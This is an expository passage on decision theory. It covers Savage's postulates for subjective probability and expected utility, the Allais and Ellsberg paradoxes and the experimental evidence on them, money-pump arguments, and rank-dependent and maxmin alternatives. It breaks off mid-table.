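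P2 makes likelihoods behave as if they add up. Suppose the person thinks A more likely than B, and D is an event that cannot occur with either. A bet on A and a bet on B both lose if D occurs. If we change both so that they win if D occurs, they become bets on "A or D" and "B or D". We have changed only the result if D occurs, which is the same for both bets, so by P2 the person must think "A or D" more likely than "B or D". Numerical probabilities have the same property, because adding the probability of D to those of A and B does not change which is larger.

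Savage uses P6 to get from an ordering to numbers. It says that if f ≻ g, then for any consequence x, the states can be divided into finitely many events so small that f ≻ g still holds if x replaces the consequences of f, or those of g, in any one of them. Savage defended this with the example of a coin. Suppose you would rather win a prize if C happens than if B happens. If you toss a coin enough times, each particular sequence of heads and tails is so improbable that you would still prefer to bet on C even if the bet on B also paid out for that sequence. De Finetti had assumed that the states can be split into any number of equally likely events. Savage thought P6 was easier to accept because the coin does not have to be fair, but he proved that de Finetti's assumption follows from it.

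We can use equally likely events to measure the probability a person gives any other event. Suppose a woman considers a coin fair and its tosses independent. Three tosses have eight equally likely sequences. If she would rather bet on rain than on any four of the sequences, but would rather bet on any five than on rain, then her probability of rain is between 4/8 and 5/8. Ten tosses have 1,024 sequences. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 614 of them, but would rather bet on any 615 than on rain, then her probability of rain is between 0.5996 and 0.6006. More tosses narrow the interval as much as we like, so only one probability of rain can fit all her bets.

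Savage's probabilities follow the usual rule that when A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Most mathematicians extend this rule to infinitely many events, but Savage did not, because he knew of no argument that made it necessary. P6 also requires infinitely many states, because a finite list cannot be divided into ever smaller events. The omelette example has only two states, so to satisfy P6 we would have to add something like an endless series of coin tosses to their description.

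### From probabilities to utilities

Once every event has a probability, an act with finitely many consequences resembles a lottery. Savage proved that the person cares only about the probability of each consequence, not which events produce it. His proof shows that if two acts give the same consequences with the same probabilities, we can turn one into the other by exchanging consequences between equally likely events, and no exchange makes the act better or worse.

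He then derived the conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern had needed. P2 and P6 yield the independence axiom for these lotteries, and P6 yields continuity. These conditions let Savage use von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof to obtain the utility function.

P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Under P7, if the person likes f at least as much as every consequence that g could have in E, then they like f at least as much as g given E. The same holds with "at least as much" replaced by "at most as much". Savage needed P7 because he had found a preference that satisfies the first six postulates but does not follow expected utility. That preference ranks acts by their expected utility plus the probability that an act comes arbitrarily close to the best conceivable result. Pawitan and Lee note that P7 makes P3 redundant in the full list. Savage and the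 decision theorist Peter Fishburn later discovered, to Savage's surprise, that adding P7 to the first six postulates forces utility to have an upper and a lower limit.

By Savage's theorem, a person who satisfies P1 to P7 has a probability P and a bounded utility function u such that, for all acts f and g:

f ≽ g if and only if the expected value of u(f(s)) is at least as large as the expected value of u(g(s))

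Here f(s) is the consequence of f in state s, and P supplies the weights for both expected values. Under the uniqueness clause, if another probability P′ and utility u′ represent the same preferences in this way, then P′ = P and u′ = a × u + b for some positive a and some b. The probability is therefore unique, and utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Both results depend on the form of the representation, in which utility is the same function in every state. If utility could vary with the state, other probabilities would fit the same preferences.

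Suppose the man's utilities in the omelette example, in the order of the table, are 10 and 0 for breaking the egg into the bowl, 9 and 6 for using a saucer, and 5 and 7 for throwing it away. If p is his probability that the egg is good, the three expected utilities are 10p, 6 + 3p and 7 − 2p. He should throw the egg away if p is below 0.2, break it into the bowl if p is above 6/7, or about 0.86, and use the saucer in between. If he uses the saucer, we can infer only that p is between 0.2 and 0.86, even if we already know his utilities. Finding the exact number with Savage's theorem requires his preferences among many other acts.

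### From a sum to a product

The postulates contribute different parts of the formula, and someone can accept some of them without the rest. P2 makes the value of an act a sum. It is the separability condition of Debreu's theorem, with states in place of goods. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, give the result for a finite list of states, at least three of them not null. If the prizes are sums of money, more money is better in every state that is not null, and preferences satisfy ordering, continuity and the sure-thing principle, then:

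V(f) = Σ v_s(f(s))

Each state s has its own function v_s, which gives what each prize contributes in that state. With only two states, the theorem needs an extra condition, just as it does with two goods. This formula does not yet contain a probability or a utility. To get expected utility, we must be able to write every v_s(x) as p(s) × u(x), with the same u in every state.

For example, Dana and Eli both face bets on tomorrow's weather. The value of an act to each of them is the sum of one number for rain and one for dry weather.

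| | $0 | $100 | $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, for both Dana and Eli | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Dry, for Dana | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Dry, for Eli | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Dana's number for each prize is one and a half times as large for rain as for dry weather, so we can write her numbers as 0.6 × u for rain and 0.4 × u for dry weather, where u is 0 for nothing, 10 for $100 and 15 for $200. An act that pays her $100 if it rains and $200 if it is dry is worth 6 + 6 = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12.

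Eli would like to spend $200 on hiring a boat, which he can do only in dry weather. He prefers more money to less in both states, so he satisfies P3. If the prize is $100, he would rather bet on rain, because that bet is worth 6 to him and a bet on dry weather is worth 4. If the prize is $200, he would rather bet on dry weather, because that bet is worth 10 and a bet on rain is worth 9. His choice of event depends on the prize, which violates P4. His first choice suggests that he thinks rain is more likely than dry weather, and his second suggests the opposite. No probability of rain can fit both choices if he has the same utility function in both states.

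Wakker and Zank describe the difference as one between ordinal and cardinal state independence. P3 makes the order of the prizes the same in every state, and P4 also makes the relative sizes of the gaps between them the same. P4 does this because a choice between two bets depends on those gaps. Someone bets on E instead of F when moving from the worse prize to the better one adds more value in E than in F. If they are indifferent between the two bets for one pair of prizes, then by P4 they are indifferent for every pair. All the gaps in E must therefore equal the corresponding gaps in F, so the functions that give the value of each prize in E and in F differ only by a constant. If the states are divided into ten equally likely events and it rains in six of them, the function for rain is six times the function that the ten events share, or 0.6 times their total, which is u.

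Detecting a violation of P4 can also require a fine division of states. Suppose that Eli's value for $200 in dry weather were 6.5 instead of 10. He would then bet on rain at every prize, so bets on the two states alone would not reveal a violation, although his numbers would still not fit the product. A die that he considers fair and unrelated to the weather can reveal it. A bet on "rain, and the die shows 1 to 4" is worth two thirds as much to him as a bet on rain, so it is worth 4 for $100 and 6 for $200. For $100, Eli would be indifferent between betting on this event and betting on dry weather, but for $200 he would bet on dry weather.

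Wakker and Zank proved that when the prizes are money, Savage's system without P4 still yields the sum, even with infinitely many states. They also showed that a person like Eli can still learn from evidence. Suppose he hears a forecast that is three times as likely to be issued before rain as before dry weather. He can multiply his numbers for rain by three, to get 18 and 27, and leave those for dry weather unchanged. He will now bet on rain at both prizes. This method gives the same result as Bayesian updating when the numbers split into probability and utility, but it doesn't require a prior probability of rain. Wakker and Zank suggest that the sure-thing principle, not prior probability, is central to Bayesian updating.

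### The shorter route: horses and roulette wheels

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a much simpler derivation that works with finitely many states. They used von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, run on a roulette wheel with known odds, as the prizes in a horse race with unknown odds. An act now assigns a lottery ticket to each horse, and the person receives the ticket for the horse that wins.

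*Subjective Probability*, a set of mathematical notes, lists their assumptions. Preferences among tickets and among lotteries over these acts satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Replacing one horse's ticket with a better one never makes an act worse. If one ticket is better than another, getting it whichever horse wins is better than getting the other whichever horse wins. Finally, the person does not care whether the wheel spins before or after the race.

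The assumption about timing implies that the value of an act is the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose Clara's travel agency offers prizes on a race between horses A and B, and a fair coin decides which of two acts she gets. The first gives her London if A wins and nothing if B wins. The second gives her nothing if A wins and the theatre vouchers if B wins. If we toss the coin after the race instead, she has a one-half chance of London if A wins and a one-half chance of the vouchers if B wins. She would have the same chances if the coin decided between "London if A wins, vouchers if B wins" and "nothing whichever horse wins". The two coin tosses are therefore equally good. Since getting nothing has a value of 0, "London if A wins, vouchers if B wins" must be worth the sum of the values of the first two acts.

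The assumption about better tickets is enough to turn the sum into products. The term for horse A assigns a value to every ticket, and unless Clara ignores A, it must rank the tickets as her ordinary utility u does. By the uniqueness part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike differ only in their zero and unit. Since both assign 0 to getting nothing, the term for A is a fixed multiple of u, and this multiple is Clara's probability that A will win. If she finds "Paris if A wins" exactly as good as a 0.3 chance on the wheel of getting Paris whichever horse wins, her probability is 0.3 for A and therefore 0.7 for B. Since London has utility 0.7 and the vouchers have utility 0.2, "London if A wins, vouchers if B wins" is worth 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35.

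Anscombe and Aumann did not need a separate version of P4, because choices between lotteries already show how large the utility gaps between prizes are. Suppose we offer Eli either $100 or a 60% chance of $200. In rain he prefers the $100, which has a utility of 6, to the chance, which has an expected utility of 5.4. In dry weather he prefers the chance, because its expected utility is 6 and the utility of $100 is only 4. His ranking of tickets depends on the weather, so he violates the assumption about better tickets. Wakker and Zank explain that the distinction between ordinal and cardinal state independence disappears when the prizes are lotteries.

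The shorter route has to assume that everyone accepts the odds on the wheel, whereas Savage derived all probabilities from preferences. Both derivations require tastes to be the same in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* argues that this assumption lets them separate probability from utility but makes them substantially less general.

### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's theorem applies to preferences among *all* functions from states to consequences. With two states and six consequences, the omelette example has 36 possible acts, but the man can perform only three of them. Six of the 36 are constant acts, including one that gives him a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten and one that wastes a good egg even if there is no sixth good egg to waste. Savage needs the constant acts to say which consequences the man prefers, and the other imaginary acts to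 attach the same prize to different events.

This requirement conflicts with his answer to the picnic example, much as redescribing the mother's treat conflicted with the construction of utility. The constant act for "a refreshing swim with friends" gives the person a swim even if the picnic is nowhere near water. Less detailed descriptions make the constant acts possible, but they also make P3 and P4 more likely to fail.

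Savage acknowledged part of the problem with the example of a man named Jones choosing between a sedan and a convertible. The worth of owning the convertible depends on whether Jones gets a holiday somewhere warm or has to pay for an illness in the family, so owning it is not a definite consequence. Savage concluded that a consequence is "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated". In practice people analyse what he called small worlds, in which each supposed consequence is an act with uncertain results in a larger world. He allowed that a small world might satisfy all seven postulates and still yield a different probability from the larger one, and he could not give complete rules for choosing a good small world.

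Even when all the acts are possible, a person's choice may not reveal how they rank them. If a hot man may choose between a swim, a shower and a beer, and he takes the swim, we do not learn whether he prefers the shower to the beer. We cannot find out by asking him to choose again, because a shower after a swim is not the same as a shower alone. The statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested a solution to Savage. The man ranks all three, we draw two at random, and he gets whichever of the two he ranked higher, so he has a reason to rank them honestly. But this works only if we can supply every option. We cannot supply a six-egg omelette that includes a rotten egg, so we can only ask the man what he would choose. Savage thought such hypothetical questions were the right method for people who want to check the consistency of their own decisions.

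## Must a choice ignore what the options have in common?

In May 1952, over lunch at a conference in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais asked Savage two hypothetical questions about gambles. Savage's answers violated his own sure-thing principle. Allais published a version of the questions in 1953, with prizes in francs. People first choose between A and B:

- A: 100 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing

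They then choose between C and D:

- C: an 11% chance of 100 million and an 89% chance of nothing
- D: a 10% chance of 500 million and a 90% chance of nothing

Many people choose A and D. A guarantees them a fortune, whereas B might leave them with nothing. With C or D they will probably win nothing anyway, and a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance, so they choose the larger prize.

Savage rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. The table gives the prize for each ticket in millions of francs.

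| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

A and B give the same prize for tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If we cover up that column, A looks exactly like C and B looks exactly like D. The sure-thing principle therefore allows someone to choose A and C, or B and D, but not A and D.

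No utility function fits A and D either. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must have:

u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100) + 0.01 × u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 × u(100) from both sides gives:

0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0)

If they also prefer D to C, then 0.10 × u(500) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(100) + 0.89 × u(0). Subtracting 0.89 × u(0) gives:

0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(100)

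This contradicts the previous result, whatever the three utilities are. We therefore cannot explain the pattern by saying that each extra franc is worth less than the one before, because that only describes the shape of u.

Savage still felt drawn to A and D, but the table led him to ask whether he would rather have the smaller prize outright or a 10-in-11 chance of the larger one. He preferred the smaller prize, so he switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais saw no error in choosing A and D. He described the effect as one of complementarity, the interaction between outcomes that Samuelson had ruled out, and thought that a one-in-a-hundred risk of nothing had little such effect in the choice between C and D.

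Allais had another example, which economists call the common ratio effect. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it famous in 1979 with smaller prizes. People choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second choice is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so independence requires people to choose the same prize both times. Many instead take the certain $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000.

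### How common is the pattern?

The economist John Conlisk put Allais's original questions to 236 people in 1989, with imaginary prizes of millions of dollars. About 44% chose A and D, 7% chose the reverse pattern of B and C, and half made choices that fit expected utility. In a pilot with 49 people and small real prizes, only 4% chose A and D. Conlisk also described the million-dollar gambles to 212 people as a series of steps instead of a list of odds. Of these people, 11% chose A and D and 17% chose B and C.

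Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, combined 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It appears most often when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one. It also depends on Allais's odds. Moving from A to B takes 11 percentage points of probability from the 100 million prize and gives ten to the top prize and one to winning nothing. When experimenters split the probability evenly, choosing B and C tends to become more common than choosing A and D. In one experiment with a nearly even split, they report, 56% of people chose B and C and only 3% chose A and D. That result counts against Allais's explanation of why people violate independence, but choosing B and C violates independence just as much.

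Some violations of independence might be errors. Suppose someone maximises expected utility and prefers the certain $3,000, but picks it only 90% of the time because of errors. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, which makes errors more likely. If the errors are normally distributed with the same spread in both choices, this person picks the 25% chance of $3,000 only about 63% of the time. They will show the common ratio effect in 0.90 × 0.37, or 33%, of cases and its reverse in 0.10 × 0.63, or 6%, even though their underlying preferences satisfy independence.

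In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking people for valuations. For example, a person might say what guaranteed sum would be as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and what sum, offered at a 25% chance, would be as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility, the two sums are equal. In an online experiment with 900 people, the researchers found no systematic preference for the common ratio pattern.

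Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, replied that average valuations are also biased under common models of error unless people are exactly neutral towards risk. They prefer to count an effect only when the majority choice changes. By this standard, the error-prone person above would not show an effect, because 63% is still a majority. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41% showed the common ratio effect by this standard and 7% showed its reverse. In the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues had collected, which covered less familiar prizes and odds, the effect and its reverse each occurred in 10% of cases.

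Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, had 115 students make each choice 11 times and recorded how long they took. People usually decide faster when they like one option much more than the other. If someone has picked the safer option at least as often as the riskier one within every time limit, and more often within some, then they prefer the safer option, for any utility function and any pattern of errors in a broad family of models. Among people whose preferences this method could determine, between 52% and 65% preferred the riskier option when both options were gambles, but only 9% to 14% did when the safer option was certain. Noise cannot explain this difference. In choices like the one between A and B, the effect was weaker and appeared in only two of three tests.

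The most extensive search so far partly supports both sides. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested 2,102 people on 20 combinations of odds. They found both of Allais's effects near his numbers. Across much of the rest of the range, the common ratio effect was modest and people tended to choose B and C instead of A and D. Neither expected utility nor any of its leading rivals predicts this combination of results.

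### Do people correct themselves?

Savage offered his postulates as standards for checking one's own choices, so it matters whether people who violate them want to change their choices. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people choices like Allais's, showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen, and let them choose again. Violating the sure-thing principle was still the most common response.

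Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people whether they would let various rules choose lotteries for them. Most (83%) accepted independence, while 14% accepted a rule that prescribed the opposite. But 75% of those who accepted independence later violated it. When people saw the conflicts, they changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 34% of 96 violations, gave up the axiom in 16% and left the conflict unresolved in 47%.

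Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the six axioms they studied are often mistakes, but their evidence is weaker for independence than for most of the others. In a follow-up with 500 people online, those who had accepted independence changed their lottery choices to obey it in 31% of conflicts. The rate was the same for those who had accepted the opposite of independence and changed their choices to obey that, so some revisions may reflect a wish to be consistent with any rule one has already accepted.

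Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd alternatives had made the standard axioms look better. They left these alternatives out and showed 237 people tables or lists that made it possible to see what each option would pay on the same draw. Under branch independence, one of the four axioms they tested, replacing a payoff that two lotteries share never changes which lottery a person prefers. Only 40% accepted this axiom. Across all four axioms, about 70% of the violations that they could classify were intentional, meaning the person rejected the axiom and kept the choices that violated it.

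Savage defended the sure-thing principle partly on the grounds that people readily accept it, but many people who have seen what it requires do not accept it. This weakens that part of his defence, although popular opinion cannot settle what is rational.

### Is disappointment part of the prize?

Defenders of expected utility can reply that the table omits how people feel about the outcome. If ticket 1 comes up, someone who chose B gets nothing after turning down a certain 100 million and will probably feel terrible, whereas someone who chose D expected to lose anyway. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests adding the frustration to the description of the consequence, so that the zeros under B and D are different prizes.

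Suppose the utilities of nothing, 100 million and 500 million are 0, 10 and 12, and that frustration lowers the utility of getting nothing under B by d. The expected utilities are then 1.1 for C, 1.2 for D, 10 for A and 10.1 − 0.01 × d for B. Someone who maximises expected utility will choose A and D if d is more than 10, so the frustration must be worse than missing out on 100 million francs. A smaller d is enough if the choices are closer, and if the utility of 500 million is 11.1, for instance, d need only be more than 1.

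We can test this reply by removing the frustration. Suppose the money goes to a charity, and the person choosing will never find out which ticket came up. If they still choose A and D, they are not doing so to avoid frustration. A defender would have to point to some other difference, such as having gambled with money that the charity would otherwise have been sure to get.

Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) argue from laboratory experiments that people choose A because they hate receiving nothing, and that certainty itself has little or no appeal. A very low utility for receiving nothing would not produce the pattern, because the algebra above holds for any value of u(0). The dislike must therefore depend on what else the gamble offers, so this too is an interaction between outcomes.

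The sure-thing principle rules nothing out unless redescription is limited. In 1991 the philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This rules out arbitrary redescription, but we must then decide which preferences are rational before we can apply the sure-thing principle. Someone who agrees with Allais will say that getting nothing is worse when one could have had a fortune for certain. Someone who agrees with Savage may deny this, and the principle cannot settle their disagreement.

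### Paying to end up where you started

Another defence of independence tries to show that violating it costs money. Suppose Fay prefers A to B and D to C. An official draws a ticket but at first announces only whether its number is 11 or lower. If it is, C is now worth a certain 100 million, and D is worth a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million. Suppose that at this point Fay would prefer the certain 100 million, as Savage did. A dealer can then exploit her as follows:

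1. Fay holds C. Before the announcement, the dealer offers to swap it for D for 1,000 francs. She prefers D, so she pays.
2. If the number is above 11, she wins nothing and has lost her 1,000 francs.
3. If the number is 11 or lower, the dealer offers to swap her chance of 500 million for a certain 100 million, for another 1,000 francs. She prefers the certain prize, so she pays again.

| | Number above 11 | Number 11 or lower |
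|---|---|---|
| Keep C | nothing | 100 million |
| Accept every swap | a loss of 1,000 | 100 million minus 2,000 |

Fay ends up with what C would have given her, minus the fees. If she would instead prefer the 10-in-11 chance after a low number, the dealer can start her with B. She pays to swap it for A, and after a low number she pays to swap her certain 100 million for that chance of 500 million. This leaves her with B minus the fees. Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump.

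The scheme works only if Fay considers each offer without thinking about the next one. A sophisticated chooser predicts her own later choices and works backwards from them. If Fay did this, she would see that paying for D at the start means paying twice for C, and she would refuse.

But foresight does not fully protect her. Suppose she gets D for free, along with a free option to take a guaranteed 100 million instead if the number is low. She knows she would use the option, which would turn D into C. She prefers D, so before the draw she pays 1,000 francs to cancel the option. She now has D minus 1,000 francs, but she could have had D for nothing by not using the option.

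This problem came up in a 2026 debate about *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on what remains of rational choice without the axiom, which it compares with Euclid's parallel postulate. The essay describes sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps. Readers objected that someone who knows the whole sequence in advance and still pays for something they could have kept for free has been money-pumped. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* likewise says that almost any violation of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can lead even a chooser with foresight to a plan that is worse than another available plan, whatever happens.

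Fay could answer that she could never have kept D for free, because she knew she would use the option, and that paying the fee is like paying someone to lock away the biscuits. This is a fair answer, but she would not need to constrain her later choice if her preferences satisfied independence.

In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a different solution, resolute choice, in which a person adopts the plan that looks best at the start and then sticks to it. Fay would choose D and turn down the certain 100 million after a low number. She would pay no fees and get the gamble she wanted. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson and others object that she would have to act against her preference at the moment of choice. If her resolution has changed that preference, what she wants now depends on tickets that can no longer win.

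Machina thought such dependence could be reasonable, and used the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets her only treat. Her daughter wins. Her son argues that she should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to simply giving the treat to her daughter. The mother can reply that he has already had his chance. She is being consistent, because the toss made the result fair even though its other outcome is no longer possible.

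A reader of the 2026 essay raised the further difficulty that resolute choice gives special importance to when someone makes a plan. Two people might have the same 10-in-11 chance of 500 million and the same offer to swap it, yet one should refuse because she planned before the draw, while the other, who has just arrived, should accept.

The money pump argument therefore proves that people must satisfy independence if they carry out their plans and judge each remaining choice only by what can still happen. Someone who agrees with Allais can reject the second condition, since they already believe that an outcome's value can depend on what might have happened instead.

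### Weighting outcomes by rank

If A and D are reasonable choices, we need a theory that permits them without permitting everything. In 1982 the economist John Quiggin published such a theory, now called rank-dependent utility, to describe how people choose. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak defended a version of it, risk-weighted expected utility, as a theory of *rational* choice.

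We start by listing an act's consequences from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. Let p₂ be the probability of getting x₂ or something better, and so on. The value of the act is:

V = u(x₁) + r(p₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The person is sure to get at least x₁, so its utility counts in full. Each improvement on x₁ is weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that improvement and r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious, because improvements that are less than certain get a weight smaller than their probability.

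With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 10 and 20 for nothing, 100 million and 500 million, Allais's gambles have these values:

- A: 10
- B: 0.99² × 10 + 0.10² × 10 = 9.901
- C: 0.11² × 10 = 0.121
- D: 0.10² × 20 = 0.2

This person chooses A and D. Raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to its weight, but raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021.

The theory keeps the sure-thing principle only for acts that rank the states in the same order. Allais's choices don't meet this condition. Tickets 12 to 100 pay more than ticket 1 under B, where they pay 100 million, but less than ticket 1 under C, where they pay nothing. Changing the payoff that the options share therefore changes the rank of the other tickets, and so changes their weight.

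This affects how we measure belief. Suppose Gail uses r(p) = p², gives an event E a probability of 0.5, and values small sums of money at face value. If she bets $100 on E, E brings the better result and gets a weight of 0.5² = 0.25. If she bets against E, E brings the worse result and gets the remaining weight, 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Her belief about E is the same in both cases, so the weight on an event depends on her attitude to risk as well as her belief.

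Gail would pay at most $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if E occurs, but would want at least $75 to sell one. She therefore has no acceptable price to name in the game John played with Patrick, where the other player may swap roles. If we took her buying prices as probabilities, E and its opposite would each get 0.25, which adds up to only 0.5.

Because Gail is cautious, her choices also depend on how she groups them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses a bet that costs £0.40 and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads, an average profit of £0.10. Defenders of expected utility point out that someone who accepts many such bets is almost certain to profit. In 100 tosses, the chance of 40 heads or fewer, which would mean no profit, is below 3%. Gail values one bet at −0.40 + 0.25 × 1 = −£0.15, so she turns it down. By the same formula, she values 100 bets as a single gamble at about £7. She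 will therefore refuse every bet if she considers them one at a time, but accept them all if she considers them together. Someone who maximises expected money accepts in both cases.

An observer can still separate Gail's belief from her caution by comparing several choices. If her probability for E were 0.25 and she gave no extra weight to bad results, she would buy or sell the ticket for $25. If she is equally happy to bet on E or against it, her probability for E must be 0.5, whatever r is. This method assumes that r depends only on an event's probability, not on which event it is. That assumption fails for people who would rather bet on a fair coin than on an event whose odds they do not know.

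## Is there a single probability behind a choice when the odds are unknown?

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. People choose between betting on red or on black, and then between betting on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow".

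| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Suppose Hana chooses red and then "black or yellow", the most common pattern in Ellsberg's account. She can explain both choices. Exactly 30 balls win if she bets on red, but there might be no winning balls if she bets on black. Exactly 60 balls win if she bets on "black or yellow", but only 30 might win if she bets on "red or yellow".

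If we infer her beliefs from her bets, as Savage did, her first choice implies that P(red) > P(black). Her second choice implies that:

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), so she seems to think both that red is more likely than black and that black is more likely than red. Changing her utilities cannot remove the contradiction, because all four bets have the same two prizes. Her choices violate the sure-thing principle, since the bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow. The reverse pattern, choosing black and then "red or yellow", is less common and also violates the principle.

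Ellsberg also described two urns with 100 balls each. One has 50 red and 50 black, and the other has red and black in an unknown proportion. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they prefer the known urn whichever colour they bet on. If people bet according to probabilities, they would have to give red and black in the unknown urn each a probability below one half, although one of them must come up. Seeing a small sample from the unknown urn, such as one red and one black ball, makes people only a little less reluctant to bet on it.

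Ellsberg used the term "ambiguity" for what troubles people about bets with unknown odds. It depends on the amount, type and reliability of their information and on whether the sources agree. Someone may judge two events equally likely and still ask how much to trust that judgement.

### How people respond

Ellsberg put his questions to colleagues and let them reconsider their answers, but he did not report what percentage violated the axioms. Debreu and Samuelson obeyed them, or said they would. Marschak and Dalkey, who had helped identify the independence axiom, violated them cheerfully. Savage also violated them and, when Ellsberg last asked him, did not want to change his choices.

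Controlled experiments have since found the same reluctance in students, business owners, actuaries and insurance underwriters. One weakness of the original urn is that even a person who maximises expected utility might choose as Hana did, just to break ties. Someone who thinks black and yellow equally likely gives every colour a probability of one third, and so is indifferent in both choices. In 1979 Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson varied the share of red balls from 20% to 50%. Violations of expected utility were most common when the share was about a third, but they also occurred over a range of shares around it, which ties cannot explain.

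The effect shrinks considerably when people price each bet separately instead of comparing a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. It can also reverse when the chance of winning is small. Ellsberg expected many people to prefer an unknown chance of winning to a known chance of 10%, since the unknown chance might be much higher, and later experiments found similar preferences.

### Savage's letters

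Savage never published a detailed reply to Ellsberg. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* (Zappia, 2021) uses Savage's letters to show that he took the criticism more seriously than his publications suggest. Savage had dismissed his own choices in Allais's problem as an error, but even in private he did not deny that he had deliberately violated his axioms in Ellsberg's. In March 1962 he told de Finetti that there might be "a grain of truth" in Ellsberg's argument, though he found it hard to think clearly about it. He had also admitted to de Finetti that he could give only a very uncertain probability for a total war in the near future.

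The economist William Fellner had made a similar criticism, and in letters to him Savage asked for a mathematical theory based on more realistic assumptions. Savage wrote in 1963 that he did not know how to build one, but "I trust I would not be blind to a better system". Zappia concludes that Savage was being cautious about method and had not rejected the criticism. Savage died in 1971, about a decade before anyone drafted such a theory.

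### A single probability without expected utility

Someone can violate the sure-thing principle and still have a single probability for every event. Gail, who gives improvements a weight of r(p) = p², makes Allais's choices, but her probabilities are definite.

In *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, Machina and Schmeidler (1992) derived a probability from preferences without assuming expected utility. They dropped the sure-thing principle and strengthened Savage's P4. Suppose events E and F cannot both occur, and someone would rather get the better of two prizes if E occurs and the worse if F occurs than the other way round. The stronger axiom requires this preference to hold for any two prizes where one is better than the other, whatever the person gets if neither E nor F occurs.

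With Savage's other axioms, this yields a unique probability. The person uses it to turn every act into a lottery and then ranks the lotteries by some function V:

V(act) = V(x₁ with probability P(E₁), …, xₙ with probability P(Eₙ))

Economists call a person *probabilistically sophisticated* if they assign probabilities to states and rank acts only by the probabilities those acts give to each prize. The function V that represents this ranking must go up when probability moves from a worse prize to a better one, but it need not be a sum of probabilities times utilities. Belief can therefore be separated from taste even if the value of an act is not a sum with one independent term for each state.

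Hana violates even this weaker condition. Let E be red and F be black. She prefers to have the $100 on red when yellow pays nothing, but on black when yellow also pays $100. Gail's formula cannot explain this because r rises with p, so preferring red over black still implies that P(red) > P(black), and preferring "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" still implies that P(black) > P(red). Ellsberg's choices therefore count against the single probability itself, and not just against adding up the states, as Allais's do.

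### Judging each bet by its worst case

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an alternative in 1989. Their theory, maxmin expected utility, gives a person a set C of probabilities instead of just one. The person works out an act's expected utility under every probability in the set and takes the lowest result as the act's value:

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

In Ellsberg's urn, red has a probability of 1/3. Let b be the probability of black, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so that yellow has a probability of 2/3 − b. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0, the bets have these values:

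| Bet | Expected utility | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
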